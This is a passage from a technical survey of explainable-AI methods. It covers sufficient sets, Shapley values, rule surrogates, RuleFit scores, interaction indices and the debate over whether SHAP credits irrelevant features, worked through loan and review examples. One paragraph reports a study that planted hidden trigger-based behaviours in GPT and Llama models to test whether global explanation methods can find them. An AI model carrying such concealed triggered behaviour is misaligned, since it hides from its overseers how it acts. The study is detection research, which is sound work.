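The sufficient set is correct because "very good" alone produces the score. The Shapley values are also correct. If "good" were missing, "nice" would still give the review a score of 0.7, while "very" would add nothing. "Nice" therefore gets about three times as much credit as "very", although of the two only "very" contributes to the actual score. Camburu and colleagues say that Shapley values give a feature's average importance in a neighbourhood of the input, while sufficient sets give the features that are crucial for the input itself.

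Some methods test a sufficient set by blanking out all the other words, not by trying every possible replacement, so their sets are weaker than the ones that solvers prove. For a review that calls a film "good" and "nice" and scores 0.7, one such method gives "nice" as the minimal sufficient set. But if "very good" replaced other words in the review, the score would rise to 0.9, so "nice" guarantees 0.7 only if the missing words are blank. A rule that comes from blanking out features therefore depends on how the method fills in missing values, just as Shapley values do.

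Each kind of explanation also omits something that the other shows. For the review with "good" and "nice", the Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.4, which do not show whether the program needed both words or whether one was redundant. The sufficient set shows that "nice" was enough, but not that "good" would have mattered without "nice".

Sometimes neither the sufficient set nor the Shapley values are adequate. Another program scores a beer review by adding up the opinions in it. One review praises the appearance (+1) and the smell (+0.6) but criticises the taste (−0.6), so the last two cancel out and the score is 1. The sufficient set contains only the words about the appearance, so it doesn't show the reader that the program also used smell and taste. The Shapley values include the other words but give "smell" 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the program treats the two aspects alike.

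Removing words can also change how a program interprets the ones that remain. A third program scores only the smell of a beer and links each opinion to the nearest aspect. In "Tastes horrible, peculiar smell", the score comes entirely from "peculiar smell", and the sufficient set correctly consists of "peculiar" and "smell". But when the Shapley calculation hides "Tastes", the program links "horrible" to the smell, so "Tastes" gets a value of +0.26, twice the size of the value for "peculiar". The Shapley values are more faithful than the sufficient sets for a program that scores only taste, given the review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing." The program used only the first "amazing", but each one forms a sufficient set with "Tastes". The Shapley values are 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second.

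These programs are all invented, so they prove that the differences can occur but don't show how often they occur in real models. Camburu and colleagues argue that complex models are likely to have the same problems, because neural networks sometimes learn simple word-based rules. A test that treats one kind of explanation as the correct answer will give the other kind a lower score because the two kinds describe different things.

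### Rules and weights as surrogates

An early comparison seemed to favour feature weights over rules. Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, trained a classifier on film reviews from a set of 50,000 and fitted surrogates that used between 10 and 10,000 of the most common words. They concluded that the weight-based explanations had higher fidelity.

| Surrogate | 10 words | 100 words | 1,000 words | 10,000 words |
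|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (weights) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Naive Bayes (weights) | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree (rules) | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Boolean rules | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 | too slow |

Random guessing would score about 0.50. The black box was a linear support vector machine, which adds up a weight for each word and checks whether the total is above a threshold. Logistic regression has the same form, so it could copy the classifier almost perfectly. A decision tree needs a huge number of branches to approximate a sum over thousands of words, but this tree had only 20 rules, and the Boolean method produced only one or two.

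The high fidelity of weights in the film-review experiment is evidence about linear classifiers, and a different black box could have reversed the result. For example, if a classifier approves an applicant when exactly one of two features is present, a tree of depth two reproduces it perfectly, but a weighted sum with a threshold can match it on at most three of the four combinations.

Cesarini and colleagues did not calculate fidelity for SHAP, LIME or Anchors. For SHAP and LIME, they measured how closely the total attribution of a group of words correlated with the change in output when they altered those words, with 1 being a perfect correlation. With 100 words, LIME scored 0.94 and SHAP −0.10; with 1,000 words, they scored 0.91 and 0.78. These are averages over only 50 reviews. For Anchors, they measured how often the rules were correct, which was between 54% and 65%. This measure is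 not on the same scale as a correlation, so the figures do not show whether Anchors is more faithful than SHAP.

### Matching predictions and matching features

A surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on different features. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested for this in their comparison of twelve methods for explaining random forests, using 11 simulations and 67 real datasets (28 for regression and 39 for classification). They ranked the methods on how closely each one's predictions matched the forest's and on how closely the variables in its splits, rules or equation matched those in the forest's trees.

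| Task | Closest match to the forest's predictions | Closest match to the forest's variables |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits | representative tree | representative tree |
| Recognising digits, with 17 irrelevant variables | tree trained on the true outcomes | representative tree |
| Exclusive-or of two variables | RuleFit | representative tree |
| 39 real classification datasets | inTrees | representative tree |
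| Numerical outcome, two subgroups | SIRUS | representative tree |
| Numerical outcome, exponential effects | Node Harvest | representative tree |
| 28 real datasets with numerical outcomes | SLIM | representative tree |

The representative tree is the tree in the forest most similar to the others on average. Node Harvest takes a weighted average of overlapping rules, and SLIM fits a small tree with a separate additive model in each leaf. SLIM matched the forest's predictions best on 23 of the 28 real datasets with numerical outcomes.

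In six of the seven rows, the method that best matched the forest's predictions was not the one that best matched its use of variables. In the simulations with subgroups and with exponential effects, the representative tree matched the forest's use of variables best but its predictions worst. In the exclusive-or task, RuleFit matched the predictions best but matched the use of variables poorly. Linear regression also matched the use of variables poorly when the simulated effects were linear, though it reproduced the forest's predictions well.

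The representative tree had an advantage on variables, because the researchers selected it by comparing which variables the forest's trees split on, and at what positions. It is also hard to read. In the classification simulations, it contained 25 to 76 splits, while most other methods needed five to nine splits or conditions. In the simulation with exponential effects, it reached 671 splits.

For classification, inTrees offered the best balance on real data. It ranked first for matching predictions and was the strongest alternative to the representative tree for matching variables. This is better than its design might suggest, since it scores rules against the true outcomes rather than the forest's outputs. But the comparison was limited, because only six of the twelve methods could handle classification in the software used.

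The overlap in features can be much lower when individual rules are compared with a ranking of important features. In *Towards consistency of rule-based explainer and black box model*, Kozielski, Sikora and Wawrowski (2024) trained random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees on 30 datasets and fitted rules to their outputs. On new data, the rules agreed well with the models, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 to 0.83 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

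The researchers then compared the features in each rule with an equal number of the model's most important features:

overlap = number of features in both lists / number of features in either list

The average overlap was 0.18 for random forests, 0.24 for boosted trees and 0.25 for support vector machines. For random forests and support vector machines, the median was 0, so in at least half of the comparisons the two lists had no feature in common. In a separate test on 21 of the datasets, rules from Anchors had an average overlap of 0.34 to 0.52. When Kozielski and colleagues gave their own algorithm the importance ranking and made it try the top features first, the average rose to between 0.68 and 0.78. That improvement is partly circular, because the ranking that guided the rules was also used to judge them.

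The low scores, 0.18 to 0.25, are a reason not to treat a rule's features as the reasons for the model's prediction, but they exaggerate the problem because they compare rules for individual cases with a feature ranking for the whole dataset. A correct rule for an unusual applicant may need a feature that rarely matters for anyone else. Even a ranking for the individual case is an imperfect standard. In the review that calls a film both "nice" and "very good", the sufficient set contains "very" and "good", while the two largest Shapley values belong to "good" and "nice". Both explanations are correct, but they share only one of three distinct words, so their overlap is 1/3.

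### Matching the model and matching its accuracy

High fidelity can also mislead someone who wants to know why a model predicts so well. Suppose a classifier is right about 90 of 100 applicants, and a surrogate agrees with it on 90 of the 100. If the classifier is right in all ten disagreements, the surrogate is right about only 80 applicants. It then fails to reproduce the ten decisions that might have justified using a complex model.

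Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar effect in neural networks that predict numbers. The measure was R², the share of variation that a model explains. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, a linear surrogate of the network achieved an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. Against the true costs, the results were:

| Model | R² against true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
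| Linear regression trained on the true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

The surrogate was less accurate than an ordinary linear regression fit without the network. Linear regression finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on its training data, so a linear surrogate could at best equal it there. The size of the gap is more surprising, but it comes from a single dataset. A reader who studied the surrogate to learn why the network outperformed linear regression would be studying a model that lacks that advantage.

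In another experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only the middle 80% of areas by income. A linear surrogate matched the network about equally well in those areas and in the richest 10%, with an R² of roughly 0.65 in both. The network predicted prices more accurately than the surrogate in the middle group but less accurately in the richest areas, a reversal that the fidelity score did not reflect.

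## Can each say how much a feature matters?

A surrogate can reproduce a black box's outputs without showing how much each feature matters. A plain rule gives only thresholds for the features it mentions and leaves out the rest. The Lending Club rule for a good loan, for example, sets ranges for the FICO score and the loan size but doesn't show which matters more. The order of the conditions isn't much of a guide either. Kozielski and colleagues compared the order of the features in rules with the black box's own importance ranking. For rules fitted without using that ranking, the average rank correlation was 0.11 to 0.15, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.68 to 0.78 when their algorithm used the ranking to build the rules.

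Developers can calculate importance scores from rules, although most of these scores describe the rules more directly than the black box. Shapley values are already numerical scores, but a feature can have the same Shapley value in two models that respond quite differently when it changes.

### Importance scores from rules

The scores that tree software commonly reports are based on split gain. A tree-growing algorithm chooses each test because it reduces the mixture of classes, and split gain credits that reduction to the feature tested:

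gain(j) = Σ (share of inputs reaching the test) × (mixture before − average mixture after)

The sum covers every test on feature j. In the loan tree that tests A, then B, then C, the tests lower the Gini index from 15/32 to 6/32, then to 4/32, then to 0. The gains are therefore 9/32 for A, 2/32 for B and 4/32 for C. C's score is twice B's, although the classifier treats them alike. Testing C before B would reverse their scores without changing any output.

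Another approach is to count how often each feature appears in the rules. In the same tree, all four paths contain A, three contain B and two contain C. B now ranks above C, reversing their order by split gain. A count measures how often the tree tests a feature, which depends on where in the tree the test is.

*Formal feature attribution* avoids this dependence on the tree by counting the black box's own minimal sufficient sets. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) defines a feature's score as the share of these sets that contain it. For the approved applicant without collateral, A and B score 1 and C scores 0. For the applicant with all three features in their favour, the sets are A with B and A with C, so A scores 1 while B and C score 1/2 each. A weighted version divides one point equally among the members of each set and averages over the sets, which gives A 1/2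 and B and C 1/4 each for this applicant. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) identifies these scores as the Holler–Packel and Deegan–Packel indices of voting power. Both scores require a full description of the model, and they count the sets that guarantee a prediction instead of measuring changes in the output.

RuleFit has its own importance measure, which uses the rules' coefficients. Let aₖ be the coefficient of rule k, sₖ its support (the share of inputs that satisfy it) and mₖ the number of features in it. Friedman and Popescu define the rule's importance over the whole dataset and for a single input x as

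Iₖ = |aₖ| × √(sₖ(1 − sₖ))

Iₖ(x) = |aₖ| × |rₖ(x) − sₖ|

The square root is the standard deviation of a yes/no variable, so a rule that nearly everyone or hardly anyone satisfies has little global importance. A rare rule can still be very important for the few inputs that satisfy it. To score a feature for input x, RuleFit divides each rule's importance equally among the features in the rule:

Jⱼ(x) = Iⱼ(x) + Σ Iₖ(x) / mₖ

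The sum covers the rules that contain feature j, and Iⱼ(x) is the importance of the feature's separate linear term, if it has one.

Two different pairs of rules reproduce the loan classifier exactly. One pair consists of "A" with a coefficient of +1 and "A, not B and not C" with a coefficient of −1. The other consists of "A and B" and "A, not B and C", each with a coefficient of +1. RuleFit's penalty on coefficients is the same for both pairs, but the scores for the approved applicant are very different:

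| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleFit importance, "A" and "A, not B and not C" | 13/24 | 1/24 | 1/24 |
| RuleFit importance, "A and B" and "A, not B and C" | 10/24 | 10/24 | 1/24 |
| Shapley values, either pair | 10/24 | 7/24 | −2/24 |

A appears 13 times as important as B with one pair, and equally important with the other. Both pairs express the same function, so even a surrogate with perfect fidelity does not determine the importance scores.

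Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Hypothesis-free discovery from epidemiological data by automatic detection and local inference*, give two reasons why RuleFit's importance scores can mislead. First, RuleFit divides a rule's importance equally among the features in it. In their example, a rule requires x₂ to be below 3 and x₃ to be at least 0, but x₂ is below 3 more than 99.5% of the time. The condition on x₂ hardly matters, yet x₂ gets half of the rule's importance. Second, RuleFit adds up absolute values, even when terms offset each other. If a model contains the term x₁ and also adds 1 whenever x₁ is below −1, the rule partly cancels the effect of x₁, but RuleFit counts it as making x₁ more important.

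Spadaccini and colleagues replace these scores with Shapley values and derive a formula for the Shapley values of a single rule. By additivity, the rules' values, multiplied by their coefficients, sum to the whole model's values. For the approved applicant, the rule "A" contributes (1/2, 0, 0) and the negative rule contributes (−1/12, +7/24, −1/12). The total is (5/12, 7/24, −1/12), which matches the classifier's Shapley values. The other pair of rules gives the same total, because Shapley values depend on a model's outputs and not on which rules are used to write it. The R package pre now includes this calculation, and its *Computing SHAP values for rule ensembles* demonstrates it.

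A developer can also score the separate conditions of one rule. RuleXAI, a software package for analysing rules, treats the conditions as players and the rule's precision as the amount to divide. For a rule r with m conditions, the index for condition w is

φ(w, r) = Σ |Y|! (m − |Y| − 1)! / m! × [precision(Y ∪ {w}) − precision(Y)]

where Y runs over the sets of the rule's other conditions. For *if A and B, approve*, the precision is 3/4 with A alone, 1/2 with B alone and 1 with both. RuleXAI's documentation sets the precision of a rule with no conditions to 0, which gives 5/8 for A and 3/8 for B. Using the actual approval rate of 3/8 as the starting point would give 7/16 and 3/16. The convention therefore changes A's lead over B from 7:3 to 5:3.

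For classification, the package by default uses a shortcut with fewer terms and replaces precision with a quality measure that also rewards coverage. On 36 datasets, a precision-based version of the shortcut ranked conditions much like the full index, with an average correlation of 0.92. To score a condition for a whole class, the package adds up the condition's scores across that class's rules.

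An index for conditions attaches importance to a range of values, which gives it a clear advantage over a single Shapley value per feature. Maszczyk, Kozielski and Sikora (2022), in *Rule-based approximation of black-box classifiers for tabular data*, used RuleXAI to explain a boosted-tree classifier of three types of wine. For one type, low colour intensity scored 0.91, low alcohol 0.73 and a flavanoid level above a threshold 0.15. A reader can see which values favoured that type and how much each condition counted.

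### Equal fidelity, different influence

Formal feature attribution describes the black box itself. The other scores describe rules that a developer has fitted or selected, and they apply to the black box only if it relies on the features in the same way. RuleXAI's index is a partial exception because each precision describes the black box if the developer labels the data with the black box's outputs. Even then, the surrogate determines which conditions receive a score.

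High fidelity does not solve this problem. Two surrogates for the loan classifier, "approve if A" and "approve if A and B", each have a fidelity of 7/8, and both correctly approve the applicant whose decision needs explaining. The first is wrong only when it approves an applicant with a stable income, a past default and no collateral. The second is wrong only when it rejects an applicant with a stable income, a past default and collateral.

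| Model | Fidelity | Shapley values for the applicant (A, B, C) | Average absolute values, all inputs (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve if A | 7/8 | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 0 |
| Approve if A and B | 7/8 | 3/8, 3/8, 0 | 1/4, 1/4, 0 |
| The classifier | 1 | 5/12, 7/24, −1/12 | 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 |

Someone who studied "approve if A" would conclude that a clean record has no influence, while someone who studied "approve if A and B" would conclude that it matters as much as income. Both would be wrong and would overlook collateral. The Shapley values in each row are exact for that row's model, so calculating them more carefully would not help. Fidelity measures only how many outputs differ between the rule and the classifier, but a feature's influence also depends on which outputs differ.

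Maszczyk and colleagues fitted rule-based surrogates to neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and boosted trees on 31 datasets, then used SHAP to rank the features of each black box and its surrogate. On most datasets, the top three features for the black box and the surrogate had at least two in common on average. This suggests that a good surrogate usually identifies the main features. The evidence is weaker for datasets with few features, because two random lists of three out of five features share 1.8 on average. The overlap also does not show that a feature matters equally in both models.

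Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, gave GPT and Llama language models hidden instructions to change their style of explanation when a topic met certain conditions, such as being controversial. The conditions that a method should find were therefore known. Each of the 14 triggers had one or more conditions. RuleFit often missed triggers with more than one. Global SHAP ranked the features of combined conditions better, but could not show what the conditions were.

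### Different models with the same Shapley values

Shapley values calculated from the black box itself avoid the problem of equal fidelity, but they can still leave out something a reader would want to know. For example, suppose two models each have two inputs, and each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One model outputs 1 when the inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. The other outputs the average of the inputs. Both models output 1 when both inputs are 1.

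| At the input (1, 1) | Equal-bits model | Averaging model |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither bit known) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(one bit known) | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| v(both bits known) | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each bit | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Output after changing one bit | 0 | 1/2 |

In the equal-bits model, a bit adds nothing when it is revealed first and 1/2 when it is revealed second. In the averaging model, it adds 1/4 either way. Both average 1/4, so the two models have the same explanation for this input. But changing one bit lowers the output by 1 in the equal-bits model and by only 1/2 in the averaging model.

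*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods, including SHAP, whose values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline and which, for a model without interactions, score each feature as if it were the only one. It proves that, for moderately rich classes of models, these values do not show that a user can do better than random guessing at inferring how the model would behave if a feature changed, without strong extra assumptions about the data or the learning algorithm. The theorem also applies to using attributions to advise people how to get a different decision or to find features that a model should not rely on.

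A different index can separate the two models. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares several, including the *leave-one-out* value, which is the drop in v when one feature becomes unknown and the others stay known. It is 1/2 for each bit in the equal-bits model and 1/4 in the averaging model. However, the leave-one-out value is zero for features that can replace each other, such as the clean record and the collateral of the loan applicant with all three features in their favour.

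A more informative repair is to report interactions separately. The Shapley interaction value for features i and j is

φᵢⱼ = Σ u(S) × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)], where u(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!

The sum runs over the sets S that contain neither feature. The bracket measures how much more the two features contribute jointly than separately. With only two features, S is empty and its weight is 1. The interaction is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/2 for the equal-bits model and 1 − 3/4 − 3/4 + 1/2 = 0 for the averaging model.

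Treating the two bits as one group would have hidden this difference, because the group's value is 1/2 in both models. Naudot and colleagues warn that a group can score highly either because its members have a strong joint effect or because several of them matter individually.

For the approved loan applicant, the interactions are 3/16 between A and B, −1/16 between A and C, and 3/16 between B and C. An analyst can assign half of each interaction to each of its two features and subtract these halves from the Shapley values. What remains is each feature's main effect:

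| Main effects | Interactions |
|---|---|
| A: 17/48 | A with B: 9/48 |
| B: 5/48 | A with C: −3/48 |
| C: −7/48 | B with C: 9/48 |

The six numbers add up to 5/8, as the original three did, but they contain more information. Most of B's value of 7/24 comes from its interactions. The interaction between B and C is positive because a clean record matters more to someone without collateral. None of the three Shapley values shows this, but a complete set of rules for the classifier would.

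Interactions take more computation and are harder to read, since ten features have 45 pairs. They also require a choice of index. The Shapley axioms single out one value for each feature, but *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out that, when extended to interactions, they no longer single out one index. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) describes the index above as a direct extension of the Shapley value. The Shapley–Taylor index, a common alternative that *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024) applies to language models, makes the interaction between A and B 1/6 instead of 3/16. The two indices differ because the loan classifier also has an effect that involves all three features, and they divide it among the pairs differently.

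### Do the axioms fit what people mean by importance?

Kumar and colleagues argue that the mathematical case for Shapley values does not make them good measures of feature importance. They mainly object to the additivity axiom, which makes sense for models that are sums but which they see little reason to impose on other models. Without it, Shapley values would no longer be the only measure that satisfies the axioms. One alternative gives an equal share to every feature that has any effect, which would be useless for a linear model, where some features plainly matter more than others. They contend that Shapley values can be just as uninformative for models that are not sums.

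Their example is a model that multiplies its features, which are independent and average zero. Suppose three features have the values 10, 1 and 0.5, so the output is 5. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is 0, because that feature averages zero. The expected output changes from 0 to 5 only when the last feature is revealed, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 5/3, whatever its size. Yet raising the smallest feature by 0.1 would increase the output by 1, while raising the largest by 0.1 would increase it by only 0.05.

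An equal division is defensible here if the aim is to explain why the output is 5 instead of 0. Replacing any one of the three features with its average would return the output to 0, so all three are equally necessary. The equal division is unreliable only for predicting what would happen if a feature changed slightly.

Kumar and colleagues also question Shapley values' use of the average output as the point of comparison. People usually explain an event by contrasting it with something else that could have happened. Shapley values explain why the output is f(x) instead of the average output, which may not be a possible outcome. In the loan example the average is 3/8, but the classifier can only approve or refuse. A refused applicant is more likely to ask why they were not approved than why their result differs from 3/8.

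People are also selective about causes. In an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations, which is the same structure as the loan classifier. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues regard this preference as fundamentally at odds with dividing credit among all three causes. But with all eight combinations equally likely, the temperature gets a Shapley value of 11/24 and each mutation gets 1/12, so the ranking agrees with the preferred explanation. The disagreement is only over whether the mutations should get any credit.

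The usual reply is that Shapley values have a clear meaning, but only relative to a stated value function. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice, and they trace much of the disagreement over attributions to it. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) leaves the choice partly to the user but says the user must understand the assumptions behind it. According to *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025), researchers have only recently developed theoretical criteria for making the choice.

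This reply answers the charge that the numbers are meaningless. The statement "a stable income accounts for two-thirds of the rise from this population's average output to the applicant's output" is precise and true, since 5/12 is two-thirds of 5/8. But the reply does not make Shapley values a general measure of importance. In the equal-bits example, the two models get the same values even though the value function is fully specified and the features are independent, so there is no dispute over how to fill in missing features. Kumar and colleagues themselves accept Shapley values in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

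### Contribution, sensitivity and causal effect

Much of the confusion comes from using "importance" for three different quantities. A Shapley value measures a feature's contribution, which is its share of the difference between an output and a baseline. Sensitivity is how much the model's output changes when only that feature changes. A causal effect is what happens when the feature changes in the real world, where other features may change as a result.

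The three can disagree even about a single feature. For example, the classifier refuses the applicant with no stable income, a past default and no collateral. Suppose that 40% of people in this position who find steady work acquire collateral before they apply again.

| Effect of income for the refused applicant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Contribution of having no stable income (Shapley value) | −5/24 |
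| Change in output if only income changes (sensitivity) | 0 |
| Change in the chance of approval after finding steady work (causal effect) | +0.4 |

Changing only the income entry on the form would not reverse the refusal, even though income contributes most to it. Finding steady work would still help, because it could enable the applicant to acquire collateral.

Even the sign of a Shapley value is an unreliable guide to how the output would change if the feature changed. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one feature that outputs 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so x has a Shapley value of +2. Because 2 is the highest possible output, any change to x would lower the output. Yet this person might try to raise x further, since it is above average and its contribution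 is positive.

Rules can be more useful for sensitivity, provided they describe both outcomes. The smallest sets of changes that would get the refused applicant approved are income and default record, or income and collateral. These sets do not measure how hard the changes would be to make.

Neither rules nor ordinary Shapley values give causal effects. The name "interventional" is misleading because interventional Shapley values change the model's inputs, not the applicant's circumstances. In the example, the 40% figure comes from an assumption about people's lives, and querying the classifier could not reveal it. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019, use some of this outside knowledge by averaging only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. Income, for example, would always come before the collateral it helps to pay for. Asymmetric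 values give up the symmetry axiom, and their results depend on how much causal knowledge the analyst supplies, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

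## Do Shapley values give credit to irrelevant features?

The approved loan applicant's lack of collateral has a Shapley value of −1/12, although the applicant would have got the loan with or without collateral. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva regard such values as errors. Since 2023 they and Olivier Létoffé have published a series of classifiers for which the usual Shapley values favour features that make no difference to the prediction, and they have proposed a replacement.

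### Relevance as a test

An irrelevant feature belongs to no minimal sufficient set and no contrastive set, so it is never needed to guarantee the prediction or to change it.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, list four ways in which Shapley values can conflict with relevance:

- An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value.
- An irrelevant feature has a larger value than a relevant one.
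- A relevant feature has a value of zero.
- A relevant feature has a value of zero while an irrelevant one does not.

The loan classifier shows only the first conflict. The approved applicant's collateral is one example. Another applicant has a stable income, a past default and no collateral. The default and missing collateral guarantee a refusal, so the income is irrelevant, yet its Shapley value is +5/24. However, for each of the eight possible applicants, every relevant feature has a larger absolute Shapley value than any irrelevant one.

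A small decision tree from Létoffé and colleagues shows all four. Features 1 and 2 can be 0 or 1, feature 3 can be 0, 1 or 2, and the classes are numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. Whenever feature 1 is 1, the tree predicts class 1. The other six inputs get class 0 four times and classes 4 and 7 once each. The prediction to explain is class 1 for the input (1, 1, 2). Feature 1 guarantees it, so features 2 and 3 are irrelevant. With all inputs equally likely, the expected outputs are:

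| Known features | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 17/12 | 1 | 5/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley value of feature 1 is

1/3 × (−5/12) + 1/6 × (−2/3) + 1/6 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0

Once feature 1 is known, the output is always 1. Revealing it lowers the expected output if nothing or only feature 2 is known, and raises it if feature 3 is known. These changes cancel exactly, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 gets +1/12, or about 0.083, and feature 3 gets −1/2. Feature 3's value comes from inputs unlike this one. When feature 1 is 0, knowing that feature 3 is 2 rules out classes 4 and 7, which lowers the expected output.

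The null player axiom does not prevent this result, because it allows features that do change v(S) to get zero too.

### Class labels and real amounts

One objection is that the tree's class numbers are only names, so their average is meaningless. If the software computes Shapley values for the probability of class 1 instead, feature 1 gets +1/2 and the other two get 0, which matches the features' relevance.

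Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, answer this objection using models with real-valued outputs. The simplest has two yes/no features and outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. When feature 1 is 0, the output is −1/2 if feature 2 is 0 and 3/2 if feature 2 is 1. For the input (1, 1), the expected output is 3/4 with nothing known, 1 with feature 1 known and 5/4 with feature 2 known. Revealing feature 1 first adds 1/4 and revealing it second subtracts 1/4, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. Feature 2 gets 1/4, although it has no effect when feature 1 is 1. If the two outputs for feature 1 = 0 are changed to 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, feature 1 still gets 0 and feature 2 gets α, which can be arbitrarily large.

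That model jumps between a few fixed outputs, so the same paper constructs a family of Lipschitz-continuous models, which have a fixed limit on how fast the output can change with the input. The features can take any value from 0 to 2, and the Shapley values at (1, 1) are again 0 and α. Because these models have no jumps, inputs close to (1, 1) have nearly the same Shapley values. The paper also sketches how to smooth the models further so that they are differentiable any number of times.

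Irrelevant features can also get the largest Shapley value in classifiers with only two classes. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for any number of yes/no features from four upwards, there is a yes/no classifier that gives an irrelevant feature the largest Shapley value in magnitude. The paper's four-feature construction could describe a bank that selects a loan application for a manual check if it arrived online and exactly one of three required documents is missing. Suppose all 16 combinations are equally likely, and one applicant applied online with all three documents, so the bank does not select the application.

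| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Applied online | no | +11/64 (0.17) |
| Each of the three documents | yes | −23/192 (−0.12) |

The three documents guarantee that the bank will not select the application, whichever route it came through. The online route is irrelevant, but it has a larger Shapley value than any single document.

These proofs use examples built to produce the conflict, so they show that it can occur in almost any type of model, but not how often it occurs in models trained on real data.

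### Different questions

One defence of Shapley values is that they were never meant to measure relevance. The −1/12 for collateral correctly reflects that lacking collateral lowers the average chance of approval. The +11/64 is correct in the same sense, because an online application is twice as likely to be selected as an average one. Relevance is a different property, and the film-review program of Camburu and colleagues showed that two correct explanations can pick out different features.

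Huang and Marques-Silva respond to this defence in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023). They point out that, in a single classifier, a crucial feature can have a Shapley value of 0 while a feature that plays no part in explaining or changing the prediction has the largest value. They add that such cases disprove published interpretations of Shapley values, including those of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who introduced the values to machine learning and took a value of 0 to mean that a feature contributes nothing.

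The point about interpretation is correct and matters in practice, because an analyst who hides low-scoring features to simplify a chart would hide feature 1 of the small tree, even though that feature determines the prediction. The other point is weaker, because measures of two different things can disagree completely without either being wrong. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it does not comply with relevance. Their proofs are conclusive under that definition, but they give someone who wants to know about average effects no reason to accept relevance as the standard.

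A defender could also say that the sign prevents confusion, which is true for the loan classifier but not in general. In the loan classifier, collateral has a negative value for the approved applicant, so nobody would take its absence for a reason for the approval. But suppose the bank with the manual checks also selects branch applications with one or two missing documents. For the same online applicant, the online route is still irrelevant, but its Shapley value is now −5/64, and each document gets −31/192. A chart would list the online route among the reasons why the bank did not select the application, even though applying at a branch with the same documents would have had the same result.

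Some researchers think it is good to credit a feature that has no effect of its own. Kumar and colleagues describe a debate about "indirect influence", in which Adler and colleagues favour crediting features that carry information about others. That debate is about correlated features, but the features in all the examples here are independent. Conditional and interventional Shapley values are therefore identical, and choosing between them does not remove the conflict with relevance.

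The relevance standard has support from database research, where Shapley values divide responsibility for a query's answer among the stored facts. *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) suggests that giving irrelevant facts zero may be a minimum requirement for any such measure. But the analogy with classifiers is imperfect. For the queries it studies, adding facts never makes an answer disappear, and hiding a fact means removing it, so an irrelevant fact never affects the answer, whichever other facts are present. In a classifier, hiding a feature means considering its other possible values, so an irrelevant feature such as collateral can make a difference while the applicant's default record is hidden.

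Létoffé and colleagues also quote a practical defence of SHAP by He and Shaposhnik, who acknowledge that studies have found limitations in it but justify using it because it has proved effective and has contributed to discoveries in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they call for reassessing the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. A successful record is some evidence that the values often point to useful features, but it does not show that a reader is interpreting any particular value correctly.

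Which side is right depends on what the reader wants to know. If the approved applicant asks whether collateral would have made any difference to the decision, a value of −1/12 is misleading, because it would have made none. An analyst who wants to know which facts tend to lower the chance of approval would lose information if the value were zero.

### Scores based on sufficiency

In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang called Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". They suspected that the calculation includes sets of features that it should ignore. They have since concluded that the fault lies only in the value function, and that the Shapley formula can stay. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, and the later overview by Létoffé and colleagues both use this value function:

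v(S) = 1 if S is sufficient for the prediction, and 0 otherwise

A feature's corrected SHAP score is the share of all feature orderings in which adding that feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one. Shapley and Martin Shubik used the same idea in 1954 to measure a voter's power by how often their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

For the approved loan applicant, a set is sufficient only if it contains both A and B. Whichever of the two is added second makes the set sufficient, so A and B each get 1/2 and C gets 0.

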